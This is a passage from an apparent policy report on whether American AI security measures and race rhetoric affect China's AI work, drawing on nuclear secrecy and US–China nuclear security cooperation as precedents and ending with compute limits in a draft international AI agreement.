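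Hostile language might have made the talks less productive without preventing them. Nothing in the public record indicates that China refused a specific American proposal on AI because of what American officials had said. The open refusals came from Washington, where Trump opposed international rules while Xi called for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems. Xi's position may be less generous than it sounds, because a country that is behind gains from almost any limit on the country ahead, and nobody has asked him to accept inspections. Critics of race framing usually worry about its effect on Beijing, but in 2026 its clearest connection with a refusal to cooperate was in Washington.

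Even there, race language may not have caused the American refusal. Trump says that rules would hold America back in the race, and he might believe that and reject the rules even if he never mentioned China in public. Washington was also already rejecting efforts to regulate AI through international bodies in 2025, before this dispute began.

The experiments give some evidence that an American boast makes a concession harder for Chinese leaders to defend at home. The events of 2026 did not test this, because an incident channel requires no concession. Xi did not have to defend accepting a limit on Chinese companies while Trump was claiming to be far ahead. A negotiation over such a limit would be a much better test.

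### From distillation to weights

The Commerce Ministry's best argument, that distillation is a normal commercial practice, would not work for stolen weights. A spokesperson can say this about distillation because developers worldwide use it and because the dispute is partly about which customers a company will accept. Nobody defends copying a company's secret files as normal practice, so Beijing would more likely deny that any theft had occurred.

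China also has a clearer reason to resent measures against distillation than measures to protect weights. Measures against distillation shut Chinese customers out of American services or give them worse answers, so Chinese companies lose something they now have. Isolating a server that holds weights takes nothing from an honest customer. In its September statement, the Commerce Ministry objected to geographic restrictions, sanctions and monopoly, but not to American laboratories guarding their own files. This is only mild evidence that security measures provoke Beijing less than exclusion does, because the advisory was about distillation and the ministry had no particular reason to bring up anything else.

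A spying allegation in November was closer to the insider threat that weight security must address. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe company secrets or national security had been compromised. China's Foreign Ministry called the spying accusations groundless and "a smear".

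*Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported that, before the meeting, American officials said Trump did not plan to raise the allegation and the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement. Bessent confirmed afterwards that it had not come up. Although the allegation was more personal than anything in the advisory, the two governments did not discuss it because both wanted the meeting to succeed. They might also stay silent about a theft of model weights if the model were of modest value, but that would be much harder if it were the most capable model in the world.

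## Whether American security measures sped up Chinese AI work

American security measures, or the language used to justify them, could have sped up Chinese AI work only if China was not already working as fast as it could. So it matters whether China is pursuing the same goal as the American laboratories, and how hard it is trying.

### The argument that the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race with China for dominance through AI began as a fiction and largely remains one. Amadori and colleagues quote his argument at length. He reasons that a race needs two competitors trying to win, but almost everyone who describes this one is in the West, and many of them gain from the story through investment or lighter regulation. He thinks the real race is mostly between American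 companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, say in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) that China's leaders have not made artificial general intelligence (AGI) a national target. AGI means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. They say most influential policy advisers in China doubt it is close, and the country's leaders mainly want companies to adopt AI so that the economy depends less on cheap exports. They found no sign of a state crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

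*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, 2026) reports that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has not tried to centralize the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI in the American way would require. The article also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

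These analyses are less independent than they look. The Transformer article is based largely on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Rendall and colleagues quote him in support of their own view, and two of the three had already denied, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that a race to AGI was under way. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy, makes a related case in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He thinks officials in Beijing know that many Americans expect the first country with AGI to gain a decisive advantage, but have probably not thought through the implications.

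The story of a race also had some basis in Chinese policy. American alarm began with China's 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument also supports critics of race framing less than they might expect. If China is still not racing towards AGI after years of being told that it is, those claims have not yet had the effect that critics fear. Critics can reply that the danger lies ahead. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, call the race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. They are law professors reasoning from the security dilemma and do not identify a Chinese decision that the belief has caused.

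One of their examples suggests that American progress can speed up Chinese AI work without any race rhetoric. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company said little about how it worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Better weight security would not have prevented this, because the information DeepSeek needed was that the method worked.

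### What Chinese companies and planners want

Toner's research centre, CSET, takes the opposite view. Its *Wuhan’s AI Development* treats DeepSeek's emergence as confirmation that the US and China are racing to AGI, and attributes that goal to China's government as well as its companies. Its *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* calls general AI a key strategic goal of research in both countries, though it describes disagreement about how to achieve it.

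CSET is clearly right about some of the companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, ten days after the Wire China article appeared, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told his company's cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

The government's position is less clear. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, adopted in March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* replied that the Chinese term has been in AI plans since 2017. The disagreement is partly about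 translation, since the term can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest goal.

Either way, the plan's reference is only half a sentence, after a list of other kinds of AI that it encourages. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, concluded in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* that the government was still focused on nearer-term applications. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on one index.

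Other parts of the plan are more forceful. It promises "extraordinary measures" to make China self-reliant. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that these measures are also meant to make the country a global leader in AI and quantum technology. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expected planners to bet heavily on robots and other AI systems. Even if a government is not rushing to build superintelligence, rushing to put AI into every factory still brings more money and people into AI work.

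Spending figures don't settle whether American security measures sped up Chinese AI work. Zhipu had raised a total of about $2 billion, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Alibaba's $53 billion plan is large. Amadori and colleagues also mention a government investment of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in AI and robotics. Their source is an announcement by the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, so much of the money is probably lending rather than a research budget.

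Low spending may also reflect what Chinese companies can buy more than what they want. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. It is therefore hard to tell from spending alone whether a company does not want superintelligence or cannot get the chips to pursue it.

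Several Chinese companies appear to be pursuing AGI, while the state appears to focus mostly on AI adoption and self-reliance. If so, Beijing could still speed up AGI work by pooling the country's computing power or funding a national AGI project. It has apparently done neither.

### How Beijing protects its own AI

China has tightened its own security since 2025. The security dilemma predicts that China would respond to American measures in kind, and this tightening is the first place to look for such a response.

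| When | Chinese measure | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Officials advise leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States | Leaks of confidential information, and detention as a bargaining chip |
| 2026 | Beijing orders Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, and limits American investment in sensitive technology firms | Loss of technology and talent |
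| 2026 | Some AI staff at private companies need approval to travel abroad | Leaks of technology |
| September 2026 | The families of some AI and chip executives need approval too | Leaks of technology |

One reason for the 2025 travel advice was Chinese authorities' fear that the United States might detain an executive to use in negotiations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the Taipei Times (2025). The report compared this to Canada's detention of a Huawei executive at Washington's request. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* notes that the advice came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province and was not a formal ban. The Manus order was also a reaction to an American company's actions, but Meta had tried to buy Chinese technology, not to protect its own.

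The travel rules have a more general purpose. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report, says the government restricts people based on their importance to the country, regardless of seniority, and that preventing leaks is a key aim. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) reports that the State Council said its new exit and entry rules are meant to protect sovereignty, security and development interests. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* quotes Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, who gives a simpler explanation. He says American companies offer salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so China wants to stop its talent from leaving.

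None of these reports lists better security at American laboratories as a reason. That is only modest evidence that better security played no part, because most of the stated reasons come from unnamed people talking to foreign journalists, and the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

Beijing's policy on model weights is stronger evidence. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and in July 2026 Xi committed himself to open source in his biggest speech on AI so far. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether the commitment will last. For now, the government restricts its engineers' movements but lets anyone download the models they make. If American security measures had led Beijing to treat weights as strategic secrets, it would probably have restricted their release by now. If Chinese companies suddenly stopped publishing weights soon after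 the American laboratories reached SL4, that would be much better evidence of a response in kind.

Tighter security does not in itself mean faster work. The Straits Times report warns that the travel rules could make it harder for companies to recruit and keep staff, and might push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers.

### Scientists who left under the China Initiative

An American security campaign can also help Chinese research by driving people out of the United States. The Department of Justice ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions rather than stolen secrets. The initiative's title named the rival, which is the most provocative element of race framing, so researchers cannot easily separate the effects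 of the prosecutions from those of the language.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, used the addresses on scientific papers to find researchers of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. About 900 left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The share who went to China, including Hong Kong, rose from 48% to 67%, or from roughly 430 people to roughly 1,750. Of the 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin they surveyed at American universities, 61% said they had thought about leaving the United States.

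The count of departures has some weaknesses as evidence about the initiative. It identifies people by name, which does not show where they were born. Departures had been rising for years before 2018, as Chinese universities became richer and better. The count's last two years fall in the pandemic, and there is no comparison group to show how many people would have left anyway.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used CVs to compare ethnically Chinese students with others as tensions rose between 2016 and 2019. The Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay in the country afterwards. In both cases they became more likely to go to another English-speaking country instead. Destination therefore seems to depend on career stage, since established scientists who left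 went mostly to China, while many of the students America lost went to places such as Britain or Canada.

The initiative also hurt research in China, at least at first. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had not. After the initiative began, the average quality of the first group's publications fell, especially among the most productive researchers. Flynn and colleagues found no clear change in how much scientists in China published.

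All three studies cover science in general, and AI may be different. According to the Straits Times report, much of China's best AI talent has emerged since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, mostly inside Chinese companies. A few experienced people could still matter a great deal to a young laboratory.

Personnel rules for protecting model weights might drive engineers to China if they treat everyone born there as a suspect. China would then gain skilled people without its government having decided to work any faster. Isolating servers does not carry this risk, and vetting the individuals who handle sensitive secrets, as Toner prefers, avoids most of it.

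### Chip controls and home-made chips

Chip controls are the American measure most often credited with speeding up Chinese technology. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says that controls on chipmaking tools have "clearly accelerated" the development of Chinese alternatives, although these are still one or two generations behind. He cites no study that separates the effect of the controls from that of China's earlier plans. Chinese manufacturers now have 41% of China's AI chip market, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. The controls must account for some of that share, because they kept Nvidia's best chips out of China.

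China's response when Washington relaxed the controls is more informative. Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, but Beijing required companies to get approval before buying any. Graylin, writing in spring 2026, reported remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that none had been sold. Trump said this was because the Chinese "want to develop their own". Beijing may have learned from the controls never again to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off, in which case they continued to affect Chinese policy even after Washington relaxed them. Beijing may instead have wanted to replace foreign chips all along and used the controls as an excuse.

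Faster progress in chips can also coincide with slower progress in AI. Graylin says most Chinese models are still designed for Nvidia's hardware, and that the government has pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to local chips before release. This work takes engineers away from improving the models. A policy that helped Huawei sell chips may therefore have held DeepSeek back, at least for a few years.

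Securing model weights should spur less domestic development in China than chip controls did. Chinese companies were openly buying Nvidia's chips in large numbers. When the sales stopped, those companies still needed chips and had money to spend, so local manufacturers quickly gained customers. Preventing theft creates no such market, because no company could plan its business around stolen weights.

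Blocking distillation falls somewhere between the two. Chinese companies that lost access to American models would have to do more of the work themselves, so blocking distillation is more likely than weight security to prompt extra Chinese investment. However, it also makes the same progress more expensive.

The comparison would fail if the Chinese government were secretly relying on theft. It would then be like the rival that builds a model because it can no longer steal one, and outsiders would see the new investment without knowing its cause.

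### Why the effect is hard to isolate

China wanted technological self-reliance long before model weights became a concern. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that China's official ambitions in high technology go back decades. It is therefore easy to credit American policy with steps that China would have taken anyway.

The $47.5 billion chip fund that Werner describes as a response to American controls was the third phase of a fund that began in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. The second phase raised about 204 billion in 2019, 47% more than the first, and the third raised 344 billion in 2024. Another 47% increase would have brought the third phase to about 300 billion yuan, which leaves only 44 billion, or some $6 billion, to attribute to the controls of 2022.

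Even this estimate could be too low or too high. The United States had already cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, so the second phase may have been partly a response to American pressure. But chip factories have become more expensive everywhere, so China might have needed a larger fund even without the controls.

Premier Li Qiang announced China's AI+ Initiative in March 2024, more than a year before Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The State Council published its AI+ plan in August 2025, and the timing could mislead someone into seeing the plan as a reaction to Anthropic's announcement.

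Economists often get around such problems by comparing people or companies affected by a policy with others that were not, as Flynn and colleagues did with students. This is difficult for weight security because an American laboratory that secures its weights does so against all Chinese companies at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Laboratories also rarely say when they reach a given level of security, and during the same years Chinese companies faced chip controls, tariffs, limits on American investment and fierce competition with each other. Graylin says the gap between the two countries' models fell to two or three months, well below other estimates, while the chip controls tightened. Even if he is right, Chinese effort, distillation or slower American progress could have narrowed the gap.

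No published study appears to isolate how weight security, or the language used to justify it, has affected Chinese AI work. The closest thing to direct evidence about the language is an anecdote in Transformer. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House published its action plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

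This is one person's remark, but it describes a plausible way for race framing to do harm: it would weaken the people in China who want to go more carefully. That would matter even if the government didn't announce a crash programme or raise its budget. The effect did not show in official policy that week. At the same conference, Li Qiang announced a Chinese plan for AI governance that called for safe and controllable AI, though his officials had presumably drafted it before they read the American one.

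## What nuclear secrecy and nuclear security cooperation show

No one has yet isolated the effect of American AI security on China, but governments have guarded nuclear secrets and materials since the 1940s, and we know much more about the results. The United States has hidden nuclear knowledge from a rival, paid a former enemy to secure its uranium, and worked with Chinese weapons scientists until an espionage scandal ended the cooperation.

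### The Atomic Energy Act and the Baruch Plan

In the summer of 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control and also made it a serious crime to reveal how the technology worked. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented the offer to the United Nations on 14 June. An international authority would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. America would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first, then discussing controls.

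Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, during the talks. The Act restricted all information about making atomic weapons or the materials for them, and allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States. It also barred exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. On paper, the Act and the Baruch Plan were consistent, since both put safeguards before openness. But both let the United States keep its knowledge and its bombs during a transition of uncertain length.

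Hatz reviews research on the nuclear analogy and reports two explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe list excessive secrecy among the causes, along with Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

Secrecy may have made an agreement harder to reach, but it did not start the Soviet bomb programme. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and almost a year before the Act, Stalin's government set up a special committee under his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, to build a bomb as quickly as possible. The programme was already going at full speed when the Act passed, so the American law could do little to speed it up. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even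 if the Americans had been more open with him.

The Act also came too late to protect the first design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was essentially a copy. Holloway estimated that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. According to Hatz, Toby Ord infers that the key ideas in AI would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, leaving rival teams close behind. The case for securing weights may be stronger than the case for securing ideas. Soviet engineers who had the design still spent four years finding uranium and building reactors, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

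Secrecy can reveal that important work is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the scientists were working on a bomb, and told Stalin so in a letter. Beijing might draw a similar conclusion if an AI lab stopped announcing its results after years of doing so.

The Act's effect is easier to see in Britain, which Washington did not treat as an enemy. British scientists had helped build the American bomb and expected the partnership to continue, but the Act cut them off. In January 1947 a small group of ministers decided that Britain would make its own bomb. The Act only partly explains that decision, because the government had approved a reactor to produce plutonium more than a year before it. Still, the episode suggests that exclusion can push a country to develop a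 technology itself, even without hostile language. The nearest equivalent in AI is cutting foreigners off from American models, not guarding the models' weights.

### Paying to secure Soviet material

In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million helping to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. This programme, Cooperative Threat Reduction, is often called Nunn–Lugar after the two senators behind it. A related programme dealt with uranium and plutonium that were not in weapons. It combined physical protection, such as guards, fences and alarms, with accounting, or measuring the material often enough to notice if some is missing.

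The danger was that nuclear material would be stolen for sale on the black market. *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* (Busch 2002) describes plunging salaries and decaying security systems at Russian nuclear sites. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts, so that the plant's normal allowance for processing losses would hide the theft.

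Moscow had several reasons to accept help from its old rival. It was short of money, it had to bring thousands of warheads home from newly independent states, and stolen material could have been used against Russia as easily as against America. Accepting the help also barely weakened its military, because better locks on uranium stores did not reduce the number of missiles aimed at the United States. The Russians worried about American spying, and the two sides argued for years over access to sensitive sites. But Washington wasn't accusing Moscow of being the thief, which must have made the offer easier to accept.

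The work lasted about two decades and took some 7,600 warheads out of service. In October 2012 Russia announced it would not renew the main agreement, which expired the following June. Its officials said the old terms no longer suited them, and by then the country could afford its own security. A narrower arrangement replaced the agreement, but after annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia ended most of the remaining joint work on its territory.

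The risk of theft by criminals or terrorists remained. This shared threat had helped start the cooperation, but it was not enough to sustain it once Russia no longer needed the money and the two governments had fallen out over Ukraine.

### What the American and Chinese laboratories did

American officials feared that China's nuclear security might fail in a crisis, as Russia's had. Busch reports that Chinese officials described their methods as similar to the Soviet ones, which had depended mostly on guards. They considered these methods adequate because China was stable.

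*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) is a first-hand account by the manager of the China programmes at Sandia, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. In July 1994 a State Department official asked for scientific contacts with China on arms control and nonproliferation. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons. Each side paid its own costs, so no American money went to China. Scientists ran the exchanges, and officials from both governments supervised them closely.

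The scientists began with workshops and training. In 1997 Sandia taught a two-week course in Beijing on designing physical protection for nuclear sites. The largest project was a model storage room near Beijing, which the two sides demonstrated in July 1998 with real nuclear material. China provided the building, the material, a security fence and instruments to measure the material. The United States provided most of the rest, including motion detectors, hand-shape readers, radiation detectors at the exits, tamper-resistant seals and a bar-code inventory.

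Both sides kept their secrets while they worked together. When the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mining, China's nuclear testing institute declined because it worried the data might help outsiders work out the power of its past tests. Nancy Hayden, who took part for Sandia, recalled that the word "transparency" also caused trouble because it reminded Chinese colleagues of the forced confessions of the Cultural Revolution, according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (2017).

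Besides a safer storeroom, the Americans gained contact with the military side of China's nuclear industry. The US embassy valued one workshop, on export controls, as its "only inroad" into it. At that workshop, a CAEP representative said his academy needed a role in advising the government similar to that of the American laboratories.

### The Cox Report

In 1999 a US House committee chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. All nine members, five Republicans and four Democrats, approved its report, and a declassified version appeared on 25 May, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report*.

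The Cox Committee's chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* alleged that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads. According to the chapter, China obtained the information through espionage, the study of published research, and extensive contacts with American laboratory scientists. In one example, Chinese scientists at a laboratory exchange pressed an American for the solution to a weapons problem. He answered with an analogy and immediately realized he had said too much.

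There is little public evidence against the 1990s programme. The committee dated the first thefts to the late 1970s, long before the programme began. In 1995, the CIA received the document that convinced American analysts that China had information on the W-88, the most advanced American warhead. The two sides first met to discuss protecting nuclear material that same year. Earlier or later exchanges might have leaked secrets, but the committee's best examples remained classified. The committee also admitted that the government had never definitively assessed whether the benefits of exchanges outweighed the risks.

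A group at Stanford University examined the allegations later that year. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) cite an intelligence panel that could not determine how much China had learned from spying, scientific contacts, publications or its own work. In the Stanford chapter on the exchanges, *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, Di Capua (1999) says that everyone involved had recognised the risk from the start and taken steps to manage it, which the committee did not discuss. He was defending his own laboratory, the Livermore weapons laboratory, where he handled Chinese affairs in the arms control group. Busch says that the programme was cleared of any part in the scandal, but his source is an unnamed laboratory official.

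Even one member of the committee, Representative John Spratt, called it "a reach" to say that stolen secrets had put China's warhead designs on a par with America's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999).

The contacts stopped anyway, amid accusations of nuclear theft. The laboratories cancelled visits and dropped plans to install the new equipment at working Chinese sites. The programme was meant to prevent nuclear theft, but nobody knows how much ending it weakened security, since there is no public record of a theft that it would have stopped.

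The end of the laboratory exchanges is the closest precedent for joint security work giving way to security framed as defence against China, but the Cox report was not the only cause. On 7 May 1999, 18 days before the declassified version appeared, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. Washington called the bombing a mistake, and Beijing suspended its arms control talks with the United States within days. The exchanges might have stopped that spring even without the report.

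The following years give better evidence of the accusation's effect. President Clinton apologised for the bombing, and the United States paid compensation. It did not apologise for the Cox Report, and Chinese weapons scientists continued to resent this. The head of CAEP wanted an apology before the programme could resume, according to Tong Zhao, an analyst of Chinese nuclear policy quoted by Pulitzer Center. In 2014 Lora Saalman, another specialist, said there was already some momentum among American officials to restart the exchanges, and that it was the Chinese side that had long been reluctant (Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014)).

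So an accusation seems to have obstructed cooperation for at least 15 years, well after the immediate crisis had passed. That is stronger evidence that words can do harm than anything in the AI dispute so far, although the demand for an apology may also have been an excuse for a secretive institution that preferred to be left alone. Opposition continued in America too. In the article Nextgov carried, Michael Auslin of the American Enterprise Institute warned that renewed exchanges could become a "Trojan Horse" through which China would learn how America protects its nuclear sites. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, blamed both governments for being too stubborn.

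Auslin's objection would apply to AI too, because two laboratories can hardly compare their defences in detail without showing each other where those defences are weak. Hatz reports a similar finding from Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, that the two sides need more trust when the technology is more complex, because sharing it risks exposing sensitive information.

The Cox Report was also harsher than most race framing. It accused China of specific crimes and cast suspicion on the scientists whom the Americans wanted as partners, whereas a senator who promises to win the AI race doesn't single anyone out. The American advisory of September 2026 is closer to the Cox Report, because it named six Chinese companies whose engineers would be obvious participants in any joint work on AI security.

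### The nuclear security centre in Beijing

The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the two countries a new reason to work together, because Washington now badly wanted to keep nuclear material anywhere in the world away from al-Qaeda. In *Continuing and Expanding U.S.-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security*, Zhang, a physicist at Harvard, describes visits to American sites, training on insider threats, and a second joint demonstration of security equipment in 2005. Zhang credits this cooperation with much of the improvement in China's civilian nuclear security.

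In 2010 Presidents Hu Jintao and Barack Obama announced a nuclear security centre in Beijing. Their governments signed an agreement in January 2011, construction began in October 2013, and the centre opened in 2016. The United States supplied much of the equipment for analysing seized nuclear material and made an exception to American law to send the centre a tiny amount of plutonium as a reference sample. A Pulitzer Center reporter saw a practice bunker where razor wire could drop on intruders and machines could fill the room with fog.

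China and the United States also cooperated in other countries. In 2017, after a decade of preparation, Chinese and American scientists replaced the weapons-grade fuel in a Chinese-built research reactor in Ghana and flew the old fuel back to China.

This cooperation went ahead while accusations of spying continued. In 2013, the year construction began in Beijing, a Pentagon advisory board alleged that Chinese hackers had obtained designs for American missile defences. Evidently the two governments could quarrel over the theft of military secrets and still work together to prevent the theft of nuclear material.

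But CAEP, the weapons laboratory, had not taken part in the centre's work by 2017, and Zhang says there had been no direct cooperation on securing China's weapons since the laboratory programme ended. Some lessons may have reached the military indirectly, because staff from defence sites attended some of the training and one Chinese agency oversees both civilian and military material. Zhao thought closer ties might also have helped Chinese nuclear scientists argue against more hawkish military scholars. The Chinese participant described the same problem in 2025, complaining that American race language made it hard to argue for AI guardrails.

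### Framing, timing and results

| Episode | Thief the United States had in mind | Circumstances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act and Baruch Plan | Foreign powers, above all the Soviet Union | Stalin's programme was under way and his spies had the design | No agreement, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Security for Soviet material | Smugglers, terrorists and underpaid insiders | Moscow needed money and feared theft itself | About two decades of joint work |
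| US–China laboratory programme | Anyone who might steal nuclear material, and then China itself | A few years of contact, then accusations and the Belgrade bombing | A model storeroom, then a long break |
| Beijing centre | Terrorists and smugglers | Both governments feared terrorism after 2001 | Civilian cooperation without the weapons laboratory |

Cooperation lasted longest in the two cases where the named thief was a third party. That fits what critics of race framing would expect, but in both cases the third party was also a real and pressing danger to both governments, and Russia needed money. Because the framing worked alongside these interests, four episodes are too few to show how much it would have achieved alone. If an American official replaced "China" with "terrorists" in a speech about model weights, the change in wording would not create the shared fear that made the framing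 believable in those cases.

Timing probably mattered too. By the time Cox's committee reported, the laboratory programme had produced one model room, and few people in either capital had work that depended on it. The Russian programme was harder to abandon over a single scandal because it had employed thousands of people and dismantled weapons that Americans could count. Any joint US–China work on AI security may be most fragile in its first few years.

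### Where the analogy fails

Nuclear security relies heavily on the fact that stolen material is missing. China's rules, like the international ones, have each plant calculate the amount unaccounted for:

*unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − closing stock − removals − known losses*

If the amount unaccounted for is larger than measurement error can explain, someone may have taken material. The method is imperfect. Busch reports that China accepts a standard error of 0.5% for plutonium processing, which would be five kilograms for a plant handling a tonne, close to the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. The method would fail completely for model weights, because a thief takes only a copy and nothing goes missing.

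Nuclear material is also easier to trace after a theft than a stolen AI model. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. Guards can put a radiation detector at the door, and governments can sometimes get the material back. So only part of what Sandia taught in Beijing would be useful to an AI laboratory. Vetting, locked rooms and monitored exits would carry over, with limits on outgoing data in place of the radiation detector, but a stolen model couldn't be recovered the way nuclear material was flown home from Ghana.

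AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who develops it. American weapons laboratories work for the government, so a committee of officials could oversee the exchanges with China and check that they served American policy. Leading AI models belong to companies that compete with each other and with the Chinese firms they would be meeting, so these companies would hesitate to reveal their defences even if both governments approved. They also make their own public statements about China, so a president who wanted to stop describing AI as a race could not be sure that Anthropic or OpenAI would do the same.

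The hardest difference from the nuclear case to get around may be that AI has no separate civilian sector. After the Cox Report, cooperation revived because the two countries could work on research reactors and civilian stores without involving warheads. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a single cluster of AI chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A single model can likewise write a customer's software and look for flaws in a foreign power grid. Laboratories could still begin with general subjects such as insider threats, but they couldn't practise on a harmless version of what they need to protect.

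Finally, American and Chinese scientists in the 1990s already agreed that plutonium should never leave secure facilities, whereas Chinese companies still publish the weights of many of their best models. Before the two countries could work together on protecting weights, Beijing would have to decide that some of its own models were too dangerous to release that way.

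## What an AI agreement would require of weight security

Whether an AI agreement needs secure weights depends on its terms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the draft's fifteen articles, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until developers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues admit the political will for this does not exist yet, but their draft is specific enough to show how a theft of weights would affect the agreement.

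### What the inspectors would count

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues would therefore limit the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, which inspectors can estimate from the chips and how long they run:

- **Below 10²² operations**, developers could train whatever they liked.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, they would report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it.
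- **Above 10²⁴**, training would be illegal. DeepSeek used about three times that much for its V3 model.

A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of models that already exist.

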